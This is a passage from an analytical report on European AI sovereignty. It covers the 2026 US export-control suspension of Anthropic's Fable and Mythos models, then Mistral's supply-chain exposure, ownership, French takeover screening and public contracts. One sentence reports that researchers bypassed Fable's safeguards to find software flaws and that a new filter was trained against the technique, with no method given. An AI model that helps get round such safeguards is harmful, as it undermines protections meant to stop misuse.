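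Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national-security export controls to do this. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order an escalation in the use of such controls on frontier models.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could find the same flaws, but the company trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a first group of American organisations use Mythos again. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the group included more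 than 100 organisations, some of them federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its future models for testing. Bove still considers another shutdown a risk for Anthropic's investors. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

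Similar cut-offs had already happened outside AI. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services when the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council thinks large or lasting cut-offs of ordinary services such as office software remain unlikely, but it considers the Anthropic case a significant further step.

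Mensch had already made this argument at London Tech Week in 2025, where he warned about American companies "having the keys" to their models and said that no country should leave the off switch to another. Days after the order, he wrote on LinkedIn that Mistral existed to keep AI outside the centralised control of states or corporations. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* reports that Brian Hall, whom Mistral had just hired as marketing chief, thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position.

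The European Commission also said the episode again showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among those calling for it. Yet The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that EU leaders did not intend to confront Donald Trump over the order at that week's G7 summit.

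The order showed what Washington can do, but it probably did little damage. Both models had been out for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on them. Customers could also use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's instead. A ban on models that companies had used for a year would be much more serious.

### What could a government switch off?

Anthropic or a cloud partner handles every request to Fable, so an order to one company can stop every user at once. An order to Mistral would not affect a copy of Large 4 that a bank had already downloaded. The bank would lose new versions and support, so its model would slowly fall behind, but it would have time to choose a replacement. A government could still ban the use of the model, but it could enforce the ban only if it had power over the bank.

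New downloads are slightly more exposed to US government orders. Many people get Mistral's weights from Hugging Face, an American company whose sale to Nvidia was announced around the start of September, according to *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65*. The US government could order Hugging Face to block foreigners, but Mistral could publish the files elsewhere.

| Layer | Supplier | Who could cut it off |
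|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Mistral | Nobody, for copies that customers already have |
| Models on Mistral's servers | Mistral | Mistral, or French and EU authorities |
| Data location and law | The customer, Mistral or another cloud company | Any government with jurisdiction over whoever holds the data |
| Data centres | Eclairion in France, EcoDataCenter in Sweden | The landlords, or lenders if Mistral stops repaying its loan |
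| Chips | Nvidia | The US government, for new deliveries and support |
| Income from large capacity buyers | Microsoft and others | The buyers, when their contracts allow it |
| Hosted foreign models | Z.ai | Mistral; Z.ai could withhold only future versions |
| Capital | Samsung, ASML, American funds and others | Shareholders could refuse new money, but not stop the service |

Chips are the weakest layer. The processors at Bruyères-le-Châtel would keep running after an American export ban, and Nvidia says its chips contain no remote kill switch. But Mistral could not easily replace failed processors or equip its next data centres. Its plans for Borlänge and for the capacity Microsoft will use both rely on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and it has no European alternative. A ban would therefore slow Mistral's growth before it affected existing customers.

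The US government has already come close to limiting AI chip sales to much of Europe. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that exempted 18 close allies, including France and Sweden, but would have capped exports of AI chips to most other countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, just before companies had to comply.

Whether Mistral delivers sovereignty over data depends on where the customer runs the model. A bank that uses its own servers is subject to its own country's law. Customers who want a host can use Mistral's data centres or Outscale, a French sovereign cloud. Outscale has offered Mistral's assistant and agent-building tools since late 2025, according to Dassault Systèmes' *A New Era of Sovereign AI* (2025). But Mistral also sells its models through American clouds, and customers who use those are subject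 to American law. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's agreement, though he said this had never happened.

The same problem affects Microsoft's agreement with Mistral. Azure customers who use Mistral's French data centres will keep their data in France, but Microsoft will provide the service. The French AI and Digital Council warns that hosting on French soil would not stop the US government from cutting off an American service. Mistral's own customers are safer, because Microsoft cannot switch off Mistral's models. But if Microsoft stopped buying from Mistral, Mistral would lose income that it may need to repay loans.

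A European customer who uses Z.ai's GLM, a Chinese model, is less exposed to Beijing's decisions than a Fable user is to Washington's, because Mistral already has GLM's weights. Mistral is the supplier most likely to withdraw the model, and it has already deprecated GLM-5.2.

Customers outside the EU have to worry about France as a foreign government too. Mistral AI's *Sovereign AI for public institutions* names HTX, Singapore's public-safety technology agency, as a customer. Mensch told deputies that export controls apply to Mistral's defence work because the technology has both civilian and military uses. France could in principle restrict such sales, as the US restricted Anthropic's. Mistral's being French would not protect HTX from such a restriction, but having the model weights would.

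### Who owns Mistral?

No outside shareholder comes close to a majority. Samsung's reported €1 billion would have bought a little under 5% of the company, and ASML has at least 9.5%. The founders keep control, according to an AFP report cited in *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65*. The same blog cites LeMagIT's claim that European organisations own two-thirds of the capital and have 75% of the votes on the board.

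Other figures support the claim about capital. Mensch told the inquiry in May that venture capital firms held less than 30% of Mistral, and his answer, to a question about an American takeover, indicated that he meant mainly American ones. The new shares issued in September make up 14.3% of the company, so a 30% stake would have shrunk to 25.7%. If half of the new money was European, as Journal du Net reported, non-European investors bought another 7.1%:

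25.7% + 7.1% = 32.8%

That leaves Europeans with about 67%, in line with the two-thirds LeMagIT reported. The true figure could be higher, because 30% was an upper limit, or lower, if Mensch left out shareholders that are not venture firms, such as Nvidia and Salesforce. On these numbers, non-European owners would hold about 33% of Mistral, about six percentage points below SecNumCloud's 39% limit.

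The board figure is harder to check because board votes don't have to be proportional to shareholdings. For example, ASML owns about a tenth of Mistral, but ASML's finance chief only advises a committee.

Luxembourg's stake gives a second European state an interest in keeping Mistral independent, but neither Luxembourg nor Bpifrance has disclosed a holding large enough to block a sale. ASML is also European, but Cafetech's *Mistral, dernier espoir européen dans l'IA* reports that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has said its investment had nothing to do with European sovereignty. He wanted it to benefit ASML's customers. A shareholder with that aim might well sell at a good price.

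Mensch told deputies that he would gladly have taken European venture capital in the early rounds, but there was none. Part of the profit on Mistral's shares will therefore go to American fund managers, even if control stays in France.

### Could France block a takeover?

The French government can probably block a foreign takeover of Mistral. As an official explained to an Assemblée nationale committee, France's screening rules cover activities that bear on national defence, public order or public security. They apply when a foreign investor would gain control of a company or part of its business, or when an investor from outside the EU would acquire certain minority stakes. The investor then needs permission from the Treasury.

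Mistral almost certainly meets the last condition, because France lists AI among its critical technologies and the company works for the armed forces. The minority threshold is 25% of the votes in an unlisted company and 10% in a listed one. Samsung's stake appears to be far below both thresholds. ASML, as a Dutch company, could keep buying shares without permission until it gained control.

France used these powers in 2020 to stop the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes components for night-vision equipment. It can also approve a deal on conditions and punish an investor who breaks them. In a written reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said it had strengthened its checks on such conditions since 2023 and meant to make those checks systematic.

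The question of how to keep Mistral French came up in August 2025, after reports that Apple was considering a bid. The left-wing deputy Chikirou put it to the government in *Préserver Mistral AI*. According to *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65*, the finance ministry has promised in writing to monitor foreign investment in the company. Mensch says he turns down buyers and is aiming for a stock market listing. A listing would make it easier for foreigners to buy shares, but the lower threshold for listed companies would also let the state step in sooner.

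The screening rules do not cover job offers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American start-up Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid to license its technology without buying the company. A foreign company could try to hire Mistral's researchers in the same way. The published weights would remain available, but Europe might lose the people who could train the next model.

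### What governments have bought

The French state's €6 million agreement for 2026 and 2027 is tiny compared with the stated political ambition. Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026) describes a plan to equip 10,000 civil servants first and eventually all 5.7 million. Spread across all of them, the agreement would come to about 53 cents each a year. It equals 0.2% of the September round and is not exclusive, so ministries can buy from other suppliers for the same projects.

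Before that, ministries had tried Mistral's proprietary models under an agreement published by the French economy ministry (2025). The trial ran until June 2026 on dedicated Outscale servers with SecNumCloud certification. The state therefore relied on its contract and the servers' location rather than on open weights.

The armed forces have gone further. They signed a framework agreement in December 2025 that also covers public bodies such as the atomic energy commission and the aerospace research office, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026) reports that the agreement lasts three years and includes models on the forces' own premises.

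For an army, sovereignty also means that suppliers cannot dictate how it uses their products. Mensch told deputies that Mistral claimed no say over how the ministry ultimately uses its technology, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. Anthropic, by contrast, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, Bove reports. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mistral's approach gives the customer more control, but it also means that only the state sets limits on how the technology is used.

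Mensch holds up Luxembourg as an example of a customer, according to Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. The Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025) sets out plans for public services and a contract with the defence minister. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was working across Luxembourg's central administration on a scale it had not reached in France, which has about 100 times the population. Luxembourg is now also a shareholder, so its enthusiasm is no longer just a customer's.

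The state-owned Caisse des Dépôts has placed a larger order than the ministries. *CDC Partners with Mistral AI* (Torregano, 2026) reports that the group and its subsidiaries are starting with 40,000 licences and may take up to 100,000.

Mensch estimated from memory that public bodies provided about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French ones 10%. If all of the $400 million run rate reported in February had been software, French public bodies would have been paying about $40 million a year, more than ten times the annual value of the ministries' agreement. That is an upper limit, because Mistral also earns money from other services, but it shows that the €6 million figure alone understates what the French public sector spends.

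Private companies matter more, since they must provide most of the other 80% of software revenue. About a quarter of Mistral's total revenue comes from outside Europe. Mensch called Mistral an exporter to the United States and Asia, and the company's September announcement describes international demand as growing, though neither gives growth rates by region. Sales in Singapore or South Korea fit Mistral's own definition of sovereignty better than one based on buying European, because customers there may also want to avoid relying on American or Chinese services.

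### The danger of a single champion

A few days before the round, French economy minister Roland Lescure warned against relying on Mistral alone. "We can't put all our eggs in one basket," he said in San Francisco, where he was meeting OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. He added that if European AI came down to Mistral, "then we're done for". Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France* (2026) reports his broader point that sovereignty requires an ecosystem of companies.

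Lescure had taken a similar position in June. In *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, the deputy Albertini (2026) asked him which sovereign suppliers France could count on if a foreign power cut off its access to AI again. Lescure named only ChapsVision, a French company that was replacing the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence service.

Mensch wants the state to concentrate its orders on AI, where he thinks Europe is already strong, rather than scatter subsidies. He has an obvious interest in this, but the argument is serious because training a frontier model has large fixed costs. Five laboratories with €600 million each would probably produce weaker models than one with €3 billion.

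Europe risks replacing its dependence on a few American companies with dependence on one French company, which could raise its prices, fall behind or fail. Open weights reduce that risk for existing models but don't guarantee new ones. France also has few alternatives to Mistral. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* (2026) mentions the Paris start-up AMI Labs, which has raised $1 billion, but AMI Labs is pursuing a different kind of AI and sells no substitute for Large 4. For now, the state can spread its purchases among several suppliers more easily for applications and data centres than for large language models.

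### Is it worth paying for?

Sovereignty resembles insurance. Suppose a company gains €1 million a year by using the best closed model instead of Mistral's, and would lose €20 million if a government cut it off without warning. Mistral's model is then the better choice only if the chance of a cut-off exceeds 5% a year:

€1 million ÷ €20 million = 5%

But the company could use the closed model and keep an open one as a backup. If that reduced the loss to €2 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The company would need to pay for chips to run the backup. For the bank with 5,000 employees in the earlier example, the hardware cost about $120,000 a year. Mistral would earn nothing from this, and the company could just as well use a better Chinese model as the backup.

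This is the best reason for most companies not to pay extra for sovereignty, and competition among American companies strengthens it. Ifri (2025), the French foreign-policy institute, argued that the investment race was pushing American technology giants to offer better and better terms for their tools, so European firms could use them to build products cheaply. The French AI and Digital Council expects those subsidies to shrink as OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Even then, a much better model may be worth the higher price.

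A model can give a government control and still perform poorly in other ways. The Next Web cites an Estonian study in which open-weight models were the worst at filtering out Russian disinformation. Mistral's best model at the time ranked about 47th of 60, though the study predates Large 4. A ministry worried about foreign influence should consider this as well as whether a foreign supplier could cut off its access.

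The insurance argument works much less well for secrets, because a spare model cannot undo a leak. Mensch told deputies that France could not let Mythos scan the army's code. Armed forces, intelligence services and companies such as Samsung may reasonably accept a weaker model that they can run in isolation, and some would pay for one even if there were no risk of a cut-off.

A single company's calculation also leaves out what would happen if the US government cut off all of Europe at once. Thousands of organisations would need replacement models, chips and engineers in the same week, and there would not be enough for all of them. A cut-off would also do more damage each year as companies handed more work to AI. In such a crisis, an independent European laboratory would be valuable even to organisations that had never bought from it, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. This is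 an argument for public funding rather than for asking every business to buy from Mistral.

Mensch gave deputies a far larger estimate of what is at stake. He said Mistral spends 10% of its wage bill on AI, and that if all of Europe did the same within three or four years, about €1 trillion a year could go to foreign suppliers. The estimate is loose, because an AI company is a poor guide to what a hospital or a farm will spend, and elsewhere in the same hearing he put Europe's annual AI spending at €8 trillion. Much of the money would leave Europe even if everyone bought from Mistral, because most of the cost of a data centre is Nvidia's chips.

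Public support can also fail to produce a good model. After the June order, Szczepanski (2026) wrote in *Fable 5* that Europe had strategies and rhetoric but lacked technological results. Large 4 has since weakened that criticism but not fully answered it. Governments that pay for sovereignty would mainly be funding the ability to train Large 4's successors, and that training will depend on American chips for years.
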